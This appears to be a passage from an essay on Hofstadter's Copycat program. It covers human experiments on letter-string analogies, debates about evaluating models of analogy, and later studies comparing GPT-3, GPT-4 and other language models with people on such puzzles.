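Besides the common answers, the students gave about 15 rare ones to kji and about 40 to mrrjjj, each from no more than two people. Some look careless, but others make good sense. One student answered mrrkkkk, which changes three j's into four k's, advancing both the letter and the length of the group by one. Copycat cannot give this answer because it cannot interpret the same group in two ways at once. Leaving out such answers is a fair way to test Copycat within its own limits, but it hides one of the clearest differences between Copycat and people.

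Burns and Schreiner also had to assume that a group of people can stand in for one person. Copycat models an individual who might answer differently on different occasions, but nobody can usefully ask one student the same question a thousand times. If a third of the students would always answer kjh and a fifth would always answer kjj, the group's frequencies would look the same as if each student chose partly at random. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether Copycat is right to model a single mind as partly random.

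Another difficulty is that people, unlike Copycat, know the alphabet much better forward than backward. Later researchers have used puzzles that reduce the effect of this imbalance. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) compares 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models on puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. People who have just seen the list of symbols haven't practiced reciting it in either direction, so they are closer to Copycat's position.

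### The xyz puzzle

Copycat agrees less well with people when asked to change xyz in the same way that abc changes to abd. Mitchell and Hofstadter deliberately made the alphabet stop at z so that the solver would get stuck and have to find a new way to see the puzzle. This is a reasonable way to study how people recover from a dead end, but it rules out xya, the answer they say many people give.

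With xya excluded, Copycat's most common answer was xyd, followed by wyz. Burns gave the same puzzle to large groups of people for his 1994 doctoral thesis, also excluding xya, and their most common answer was wyz.

Copycat's preferences look better if one considers final temperatures as well as frequencies. Copycat finds wyz less often than people do, but by Marshall's figures its average final temperature for wyz is low, which means it rates the answer as a good one. Hofstadter and Mitchell say that final temperatures gave them some of their most important insights into the program's "personality".

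Researchers can also compare Copycat's temperature with people's answers. Copycat ends with a much higher temperature on the two common answers to mrrjjj than on kjh or lji, which are answers to kji. This means that it finds less structure to support the mrrjjj answers. The students gave a wider variety of answers to mrrjjj, as one might expect if they also found it harder to see a clear pattern. But mrrjjj has six letters and kji has three, so there are more ways to give an odd answer to mrrjjj. Asking people to rate a set of answers would be a more direct test, and Burns and Schreiner said they had begun to do this.

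Even if Copycat's answers matched people's perfectly, that would not show that people reach them the way Copycat does, because another program, ACME, can also produce both of Copycat's common answers to xyz. It gave wyz when Burns and Holyoak made it favor matching the start of one string with the end of the other, and xyd when they removed its information about which letters follow which. Without either change, it answered zyw, which some people also give but Copycat never has.

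Two very different mechanisms can therefore produce the same popular answers, although Copycat does not need anyone to change its preferences between runs. Burns and Holyoak did not try to match the frequencies of people's answers, so their experiment does not show that ACME could match them as well as Copycat.

### How one puzzle affects the next

Burns and Schreiner were more interested in how solving one puzzle affects how people solve the next. Hofstadter's group held that building a description is central to analogy. If people do build a description of each puzzle, they might carry it over to the next, and some descriptions should carry over more easily than others.

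Solving mrrjjj first had a large effect on students' answers to kji. Of those who started with kji, 21% answered kjj and 36% answered kjh. Of those who had already solved mrrjjj, 58% answered kjj and 12% answered kjh.

The effect was also lopsided. Of the 34 students who first answered mrrkkk, 23 then answered kjj, which applies much the same rule to a single letter. Of the 14 who first answered kjj, only 2 then answered mrrkkk, and 3 answered mrrjjk.

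Burns and Schreiner explain this by how much structure each puzzle allows. The letters in mrrjjj form no alphabetical sequence, so a description of the puzzle is simple and easy to reuse. But kji runs backward through the alphabet, which can lead students to a detailed description that fits mrrjjj badly. Four students gave the odd answer mrriii, which nobody gave when solving mrrjjj first. Three of them had just answered kjh and may have carried over the idea of moving backward.

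A second experiment reversed the situation. The example was now aabbcc changing to aabbcd, and 104 other students again had to change kji and mrrjjj. The six letters of aabbcc match those of mrrjjj one for one but are hard to match with the three letters of kji. Burns and Schreiner predicted that answers would now carry over more readily from kji to mrrjjj than in the other direction, and they did. Of the 17 students who began with kjj, 14 went on to answer mrrjjk, while only 10 of the 23 who began with mrrjjk went on to answer kjj.

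The results support the view that the way people describe a puzzle matters, and they are much more convincing because the reversal was predicted in advance rather than explained afterward. But the explanation does not account for why most students who started with kjj in the first experiment did not carry the simple rule over to mrrjjj. Burns and Schreiner say kjj needs very little structure, so these students should have had no elaborate description to get in their way.

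The results also give less support to Copycat than to the general idea behind it. Copycat starts every puzzle from the same state, so it cannot show any effect of order. Burns and Schreiner acknowledge this and add that ACME or SME might also explain the results if set up appropriately.

### What makes a model good

Hofstadter did not think that a model of analogy should have to match the average answers of a large group. In passages from the 1995 book that Forbus and colleagues quote, he says that psychologists want a program to behave like "Average Ann and Typical Tom". He proposes other standards:

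- Answers that seem obvious to people should come up often, and far-fetched ones rarely.
- Answers that seem subtle but elegant should come up rarely, but the program should rate them highly.
- If earlier puzzles change which answers people prefer, they should change the program's preferences too.
- The program's usual routes to an answer should seem plausible to people.

Hofstadter thought that researchers could judge all this in casual conversations with a few friends, without averages or questionnaires.

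Copycat does not meet all of these demanding standards. Earlier puzzles changed the students' preferences a great deal, but Copycat remembers nothing between runs, so it clearly fails to reproduce that effect. Its performance on wyz looks good if wyz is a subtle answer, because Copycat finds it fairly rarely and gives it a low temperature. Hofstadter considered it subtle, and wrote that the process of reaching it was "very similar, on an abstract level" to a conceptual revolution in science. But people in Burns's experiment gave wyz more often than any other answer, so it may be less subtle than he thought.

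Forbus and colleagues call Hofstadter's standards "eminently reasonable" but criticize the way he wanted to check them. They argue that a researcher who can ask only a few friends will find it hard to discover that he is wrong. People who do not care about his hopes are more likely to surprise him. The wyz result is a good example, since friends who enjoyed these puzzles as much as Hofstadter did might well have shared his view of what was subtle.

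They also point out that people cannot observe all of their own mental processes, so even a sincere report may leave out what matters most. Their own group had run several scores of studies. In some, people interpreted comparisons freely or rated them, and others measured reaction times. They call the results of Mitchell's study of people "mixed" and say more work of that kind would be extremely valuable. They praise French for testing people on his Tabletop puzzles, but ask whether results from such small domains apply to the rest of life.

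They say that Hofstadter's description would startle most cognitive psychologists, who want to know how people think and would find their job much easier if they only had to match answers. This correction is fair, and it also applies to the comparison between Copycat and the students, which mostly compared answers. The experiments on puzzle order reveal more about how people think, because they show what people carry from one puzzle to another.

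### Ordinary and exceptional minds

Hofstadter rejected averages mainly because he wanted to model very good thinkers. He asked why anyone would spend time on "lackluster intellects" when they could try to imitate someone like the physicist Richard Feynman or the columnist Ellen Goodman. He argued that where experts and beginners have very different tastes, the average taste of beginners is the wrong standard for a program meant to imitate an expert. He accepted ordinary psychological methods for studying one or a few mental mechanisms that nearly everyone might share.

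This is a good argument for Letter Spirit, the group's typeface program, because nobody would judge a typeface by comparing it with the average attempt of a hundred people who had never designed one. But it is a weaker defense of Copycat. Hofstadter and Mitchell meant Copycat to show abilities at the core of human thought, and they regularly support their choice of answers by saying what "most people" feel, so they can't easily dismiss a survey that finds different preferences.

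Researchers can also study exceptional thinkers without relying on their own intuition or conversations with friends. Forbus and colleagues mention studies of Kepler's writings, of analogies used by the physicists James Clerk Maxwell and Michael Faraday, and of scientists working in microbiology laboratories. They think this research suggests that great thinkers use many of the same processes as ordinary college students. Even if that is wrong, the research shows that other people can check claims about exceptional thinking against a record.

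Forbus and colleagues conclude that their own group wanted to understand general mechanisms, while Hofstadter seemed to want a detailed model of one or a few extraordinary people doing a complex task in which taste matters. They call this "a unique and highly interesting project", but deny that it could be a model for the whole field. Hofstadter would probably not have accepted that his project was limited to extraordinary people, since he considered fluid concepts central to everyone's thinking.

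### The claim that research rests on intuition

Hofstadter gave a broader defense in a preface called "The Knotty Problem of Evaluating Research". He argued that AI was still looking for its foundations, so any project in the field rested about 90 percent on intuition. He acknowledged that this was dangerous to put in print. He also dismissed several other AI programs, often because they did not fit his intuitions. The book's index has an entry on the "ambitiousness yet boringness" of Soar, a well-known symbolic program.

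He had a point, because researchers in 1995 could not run a single experiment to decide whether to study letter strings, logic or neural networks. They had to choose a direction before they had much evidence, and anyone who thought their own choice was purely objective was probably mistaken.

A psychologist who reviewed the book that year nevertheless thought Hofstadter was close to withdrawing from the argument. The reviewer replied that even if only a tenth of a project rests on something firmer than intuition, that tenth could become part of the foundation the field needs. The reviewer added that researchers who want others to build on their intuitions have to give them some reason to share them. Still, the reviewer thought the project's basic ideas might be right.

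The reviewer's reply seems stronger. Intuition is a good source of ideas, and it can justify spending several years on a risky project. An idea is no less likely to be true because someone had it while watching himself do a puzzle. But once a program runs, people can compare it with something other than the intuition that produced it. Mitchell did this with her surveys, so the group's practice was in some ways better than Hofstadter's defense of it.

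The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had edited *The Mind's I* with Hofstadter, was one of the group's more sympathetic readers. He reviewed the 1995 book in *Hofstadter's quest* (1996). His support carries some weight because he had thought a great deal about minds and machines, but he was not an independent judge. In a later review of books by Hofstadter and Minsky, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Dennett’s Special Pleading*, he calls himself "much too close, personally and intellectually" to both men to write a proper academic review. He adds that each of the academic circles he moves in has its own way of not taking them seriously. The blog post interprets this as an admission that he simply likes their books, even though the books do not meet the standards of any of the fields concerned.

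### Think-aloud records in symbolic AI

Researchers in symbolic AI also used people's reports of their own thinking, as Newell and Simon did when they developed the General Problem Solver. Forbus and colleagues include protocol analysis, the study of think-aloud records, among their methods. Hofstadter's interest in how thinking seems to the thinker therefore does not show whether he belongs to GOFAI.

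Newell and Simon's method differed from Hofstadter's in ways that affect how far one can trust the results. Newell and Simon recorded other people, who had no theory to defend. These people spoke as they worked, so they had less chance to forget a wrong turn or tidy their reasoning afterward. Other researchers could also read the record and disagree about what it showed. When Hofstadter watched himself solve a number sequence, nobody else could examine what he had seen.

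Think-aloud records also suit Newell and Simon's theory better than they suit Hofstadter's. A person solving an equation can easily say, "I'll get rid of the x on the right." The General Problem Solver works in steps of about this size, so a researcher can compare what the person says with what the program does. But nobody could report that a scout codelet had just considered matching the c in aabc with the j in ijkk, because Hofstadter's theory places such events below the level of thoughts, where people cannot observe them.

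If Hofstadter was right about the mind, researchers can learn from introspection what a model should produce but very little about the mechanism. A person can notice getting stuck on xyz, suddenly seeing the string as running backward and then feeling sure of the answer, but cannot tell whether codelets, a network like ACME or something else produced that experience.

Metacat, Marshall's successor to Copycat, would be easier to compare with what people say about their thinking, because it records the main events in each run. A researcher could ask people to think aloud while solving the xyz problem and see whether they reported similar events in a similar order. This would test whether Metacat meets Hofstadter's requirement that the way a program reaches an answer seem plausible to people, without relying on his friends' opinions.

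## Random choice without learning from data

Hofstadter and Mitchell compared Copycat's answers with people's, but they never trained its concepts or link lengths on a large collection of solved puzzles. By the 2010s, many of the most successful AI systems got their knowledge from this kind of training. Copycat could now look old-fashioned because it was not "statistical", even though random choice affects almost everything it does.

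### Two meanings of "statistical"

A program can be statistical in the sense that it makes weighted random choices as it runs, so one can predict only how often it will give each answer. It can also be statistical in the sense that it uses statistical learning, where a training procedure sets its numbers from many examples. Copycat is statistical only in the first sense, because its stored knowledge stays the same even after a thousand runs on one puzzle.

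Unlike Copycat, a language model can learn everything from data and choose nothing at random. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a weight, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. The simple formula that imitates Copycat's choices works here too, with 1/*T* in place of *k*. Researchers who test these models often set *T* to zero, which makes the model always take the token with the most weight.

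| System | Random choices while running | Numbers learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| SME | No | No |
| Copycat | Yes | No |
| Language model at temperature zero | No | Yes |
| Language model at an ordinary temperature | Yes | Yes |

"Non-statistical" therefore describes where Copycat's knowledge came from, but not how the program runs. Even the claim about its knowledge needs a small qualification, because a programmer who changes a parameter after disliking an answer is informally fitting the program to data, though with very few examples. In her 2021 survey of analogy programs, Mitchell calls Copycat's architecture and the tuning of its parameters "complicated and somewhat ad hoc".

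A program can also use probability theory without learning from data. Mitchell describes one by Depeweg and colleagues that solves Bongard problems, the picture puzzles that Phaeaco worked on. For each puzzle, it generates up to 300,000 random rules from a grammar written by people and favors short rules that fit the pictures. It could handle only 39 of the original 100 problems, but it solved 35 of those. Mitchell credits Phaeaco with reliably solving about 10.

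### Why Hofstadter rejected data-driven AI

According to James Somers's profile of him in The Atlantic, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* (2013), Hofstadter thought the projects then making AI famous had little to do with intelligence. They included Apple's voice assistant Siri and Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an extract from the profile, gives Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He agreed that it played very good chess, but asked whether this explained how Kasparov understood a chessboard. He saw little reason to master a task if doing so brought no such insight.

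Hofstadter objected to any system that performed well without showing how people think, whether or not it learned from data. That included Deep Blue, which won mainly by searching through an enormous number of possible moves. He had given up his first number-sequence program for a related reason: its store of mathematical facts hid the general ability he wanted to study.

He also thought that such machines understood nothing. *Hofstadter on Watson and Siri* (Durusau, 2014) quotes an interview in which he distinguishes machines that seem intelligent on the surface from machines that think. According to the post's heading, he considered Watson and Siri "absolutely vacuous".

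In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), Hofstadter gave his fullest explanation of what was missing. Google Translate had translated a German sentence meaning "The maid brought in the soup" as "The maid entered the soup." He took this to show that the words had no meaning for the program, and he blamed the Eliza effect for people's impression that there was thinking behind them.

His other example was a drive from Bloomington to Chicago to give a lecture. Traffic stopped on the freeway, and some drivers tried to cross the grass strip to the other side. A few got stuck in the mud. He had to weigh that risk against being late, and later to decide how far to exceed the speed limit. All of this was part of driving, he said, and unlike in a chess position, nobody had marked out in advance which facts mattered. The 1992 paper on high-level perception had made much the same complaint about programs that receive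 finished descriptions.

A machine's success at a task still doesn't explain how people do it. But Hofstadter also made a prediction about performance. He told Quartz that a computer could not produce elegant translations at a human level without humanlike thinking, because the world was too complex. By 2023, he was listing translation among the goals he had once thought computers could not reach but had since seen them reach.

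### The field's answer

The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) quotes Somers's summary of Hofstadter's career after *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: "then AI changed, and Hofstadter didn't change with it". Another extract from the same profile, *Whatever happened to Douglas Hofstader?* (2013), says that the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* did not mention his name in more than 1,000 pages.

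David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, did not dispute Hofstadter's description of his work. Asked whether the team had tried to model human cognition, he told Somers, "Absolutely not" (IT Jungle, 2014). They wanted a machine that could win at *Jeopardy!* The New Atlantis quotes him calling Hofstadter's work inspiring and saying that the features systems like his rely on are not even shadows of what they represent. But he wanted to build computer systems that do something, and he did not think that "the short path to that is theories of cognition".

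Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google who co-wrote the textbook, gave a similar answer. He thought Hofstadter was working on a really hard problem, and added, "I guess I wanted to do an easier problem."

Ferrucci and Norvig were explaining their career choices, and neither said that Hofstadter was wrong about the mind. The neglect of his work is therefore poor evidence that he was wrong, but it does show how little the work offered engineers. Even Tabletop had needed new concepts and codelets, and nobody could estimate how many more a quiz-playing program would need.

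The New Atlantis blames the neglect on a preference for making things over thinking about them. One of its readers replied that academics had once derided the statistical approach so much that they delayed useful applications for decades. The reader also thought Hofstadter had missed out by working largely in isolation, and the blogger agreed that Hofstadter had made his own isolation worse.

Machine-learning practitioners were not necessarily hostile. Parker (2014) praised both the profile and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in *The People Who Would Teach Machines to Learn*, a post on a machine-learning company's blog. However, the profile left out Hofstadter's view of deep learning, an important question raised in Mind Hacks' *Hofstadter’s digital thoughts* (2013). Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, combining statistics with an architecture loosely based on the brain. Hofstadter's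 contrast between studying the mind and processing data fitted these networks less well than it fitted Watson.

### Mitchell's comparison with deep learning

In her survey, Mitchell compares the design behind Copycat, which she helped write, with deep learning. She credits the program with building its own descriptions and avoiding exhaustive search, but acknowledges that its concepts are handwritten and fixed and that it does not retrieve situations from memory.

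Deep learning has almost the opposite strengths. A network can start from pixels and learn what it needs without anyone supplying a list of concepts. Mitchell worried that nobody could easily tell what a network had learned, and she illustrated this with puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, where the solver chooses from eight figures.

Barrett and colleagues trained networks on 1.2 million such puzzles. Their best network chose the right figure 63% of the time on new puzzles of the same kind, where guessing would give 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspected the puzzles were too similar and made a more varied set of 70,000, on which the same type of network scored 15%. The best network they tried reached 60%, and college students scored about 84%.

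Then Hu and colleagues found a flaw in the new set. Each wrong answer was a copy of the right one with a single feature changed. If most of the eight answers were black, most were pentagons and most were large, the right answer was the large black pentagon. A network that saw only the eight answers, not the puzzle, scored about 90%.

Mitchell also doubted that such training was a sensible way to study analogy. People take Raven's test without practicing on thousands of examples, and practice would spoil it as a measure of general ability. She recommended puzzles that a system could attempt with little or no training on that kind of puzzle. Large language models soon made this possible. Their designers train them to predict text in general, so researchers could give them letter-string puzzles without training them on such puzzles first.

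### GPT-3 against college students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu did this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text. The paper appeared in a journal in 2023. Holyoak had tried a very different program, ACME, on letter strings three decades earlier.

The new puzzles used six kinds of change. One replaced the last letter with its successor (abcd to abce), another removed a repeated letter, and a third put a jumbled string in order. The string to change could be as simple as ijkl or require up to three "generalizations". Some of these resemble Copycat's slippages. In iijjkkll, the program must treat each group as a single letter, and lkji runs backward.

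GPT-3 did better overall than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so if the students solved 50% of the puzzles, GPT-3 would solve about 64%. Most of the advantage came from the puzzles with no generalizations. Each added generalization cut GPT-3's odds of success by about half and the students' by about a third. The kinds of puzzle that were hard for people also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7.

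Given that abc changes to abd, GPT-3 could often apply the rule even to words, completing puzzles like the one that begins "cold cool warm". Copycat has no way to attempt this. However, GPT-3's scores depended on the wording of the question and fell when the researchers put the puzzle into a full sentence.

This kind of score also requires a correct answer, and Hofstadter had designed the puzzles not to have one. Webb and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which answer counted. Marking only one answer to kji as correct would have failed most of Burns and Schreiner's students, even though they often had good reasons for their answers.

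### Altered alphabets

In *Response*, a reply first released in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in its training text, since many web pages discuss them. They shuffled the alphabet so that it began x, y, l, k, w, b, and told the solver to use the new order. They also changed the step size, so that the last letter moved two places and xylk became xylb.

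With both alterations, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the shuffled alphabet. The 121 students who tried the altered puzzles did about as well as on the originals. Hodel and West tested the students to check that the altered puzzles were still fair. They did not take the students' higher scores as proof that GPT-3 couldn't reason, because adults would also outscore children who can reason.

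Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To move two places on from k, the solver has to find k's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. The researchers gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, that could write and run code. It mostly used the code to look up letters' positions, without anyone suggesting this.

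GPT-4 with code answered 70 of 120 puzzles correctly, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. Without code it did much worse. Of its 50 errors with code, 23 followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example. For instance, if swapping the second and fourth letters sorted the first string, GPT-4 might swap the same two positions in the next string instead of sorting it.

This was a good experiment because it separated finding a rule from looking up a letter. But it was small, and people don't need to write code to find the letter after k. One could also reasonably argue that using an unfamiliar order is part of the ability these puzzles were meant to test.

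*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then reported a larger study, with 263 people and three OpenAI models. The study used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. The table shows average accuracy over all the alphabets used for each number of generalizations.

| Solver | None | One | Two | Three |
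|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On puzzles with no generalizations, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet became stranger. The gap between people and models was smaller on harder puzzles, partly because people did badly too. Some people may have given sensible answers that were marked wrong, since 39% of people's errors in an earlier set of Lewis and Mitchell's results followed a valid alternative rule.

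Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models directly for the letter before or after another in the new alphabets, and the models were usually right. This weakens the counting explanation for steps of one place, though a model might find an adjacent letter when asked for it alone and still fail when that is one part of a puzzle. The study did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, or prompts that ask a model to work step by step. Its scores measure how GPT-3 and GPT-4 answered immediately, and are weak evidence about the much stronger models that followed.

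### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers still rely on older or smaller models. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3.1, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on finding the next letter. It scored 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% or less with each shuffled one and 15% with symbols, where guessing would give 10%. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* appeared in a journal in 2026 but was first released in 2024. It found that children and adults easily applied what they knew to Greek letters and symbols, while the models of that time did not. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) says that people do significantly better than language models on letter strings, but its evidence is Lewis and Mitchell's study.

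Results already varied among the models of 2024. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) used puzzles that require turning facts about words into strings of characters. According to the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3 matched people on this task, but two other models did not.

Counting, at least, is now much less of an obstacle. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which six models counted letters. They were right in 80.3% of 3,000 attempts when they answered without reasoning first, and in 99.3% when they reasoned at length. On one item, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers out of 100 to 100 out of 100. If Webb and colleagues were right about what held GPT-4 back, models like these should be able to handle shuffled alphabets without code. The test did not include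 analogies, so it did not check this prediction.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied small Gemma and Qwen models by copying a model's internal activity on one puzzle into its run on another and measuring how the answer changed. It describes a three-stage process in which the network turns particular letters into something like variables, finds the pattern in the variables, and then retrieves the letter it needs. More examples in the prompt strengthen this process.

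With two worked examples, both models could usually replace the last letter with its successor. Replacing the first letter with its predecessor was harder, and Gemma got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged third letter correctly. The models are small, so their scores matter less than the mechanism. If the description of that mechanism is right, a network can acquire something that works like a symbol without anyone programming it in. Such a network would fail the origin test for being symbolic but come much closer to passing the structure test.

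In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) call models' grasp of high-level relations "emerging but limited". They found that models succeed when their internal representations of two situations have closely matching structures, and often fail when the alignment is weak or misplaced. This sounds more like Gentner's theory than Hofstadter's.

*ARCANA* (2026) describes a system called ConceptSIR that borrows Copycat's design directly. A language model replaces the Slipnet, and pieces of program code that the system runs on the puzzle replace codelets. The system uses feedback from each attempt to revise both its concepts and its code. This design avoids the old complaint about handwritten concepts, but slippage now happens somewhere inside the language model, where it is much harder to observe than in Copycat, which lets one watch the links between concepts change length.

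### Hofstadter's change of view

In his June 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had thought of computers as rigid and had expected it to take hundreds of years for them to approach human thinking. By then he believed they might soon be far more intelligent than people. He said he thought about this almost all the time and that it terrified and depressed him. He also wondered whether the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

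The writer Gwern Branwen, who published excerpts from the interview, considered it important because many people had trusted Hofstadter's authority when he dismissed deep learning. Branwen noted that Hofstadter had also criticized "compute-heavy GOFAI", which fits Hofstadter's view of himself as an opponent of both camps.

Branwen soon concluded that the change was less sudden than it looked. In a 2019 book, Mitchell describes a meeting at Google in May 2014 where Hofstadter told about 20 engineers that he was terrified. He admitted there that he had been "dead wrong" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* to say that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. A music program called EMI had disturbed him more. At a leading music school, he once had a pianist play one of EMI's mazurkas and one by Chopin, and many of the faculty thought the program's piece was the real Chopin. He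 feared that the qualities he most valued in people would turn out to be a "bag of tricks".

Hofstadter expressed the same worry in the 2017 Quartz interview, where he also discussed the maid and the soup. He had pictured machines approaching human intelligence and leveling off before surpassing it, but after Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, he had begun to wonder whether they would surpass it.

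Branwen thought that only one of two views of AI could be right, and that Hofstadter had "finally flipped" to the one that expects larger networks and more data to produce intelligence. That fairly describes what Hofstadter now expected machines to do, but it goes too far if it means that he had accepted trained networks as an account of human thinking. He said that the models made him doubt how complex the mind was, but he did not say that people think the way the models do. His public statements were also inconsistent. An article he wrote for The Atlantic at about the same time was so different in tone that Branwen briefly wondered whether the interview was a deepfake.

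### What the success of trained networks shows

GPT-3's results show that a program can solve many letter-string puzzles without anyone writing concepts such as "successor" or "opposite" into it. Nobody had to choose 60 concepts and set their depths. The knowledge still came from people in a sense, because GPT-3 learned from text written by people who had those concepts, and some of that text may have discussed these puzzles.

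The results also count against some of the group's general arguments. Hofstadter and Mitchell held that a network with concepts spread over many nodes has no counterpart to slippage. GPT-3 is such a network, and it solved some puzzles in which a group of letters has to be treated as a single letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell could reply that training had produced something like the definite cores they thought slippage required. The variables in the Gemma and Qwen models give that reply some support, although they had not expected cores to appear in this way.

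A high score cannot settle whether Copycat was wrong about people, because very different mechanisms can give the same popular answers, as ACME and Copycat had already shown. Even the correlation of 0.7 between GPT-3's difficulties and the students' has more than one explanation. Webb and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might have developed mechanisms similar to those in people. Hodel and West suggested that people rarely write out solutions to puzzles they find hard, so GPT-3 had fewer of those solutions to learn from.

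A better comparison would use the language model the way Burns and Schreiner used Copycat. Researchers could run it a thousand times on kji at an ordinary temperature, count every answer instead of marking one as correct, and compare the frequencies with people's. They could also give it mrrjjj first and see whether its answers to kji shift toward kjj, as the students' did. Unlike Copycat, a language model might well show this shift, because the earlier puzzle stays in its input. Webb and colleagues also found that context both helped and hurt GPT-3 on number puzzles, much as it does people.
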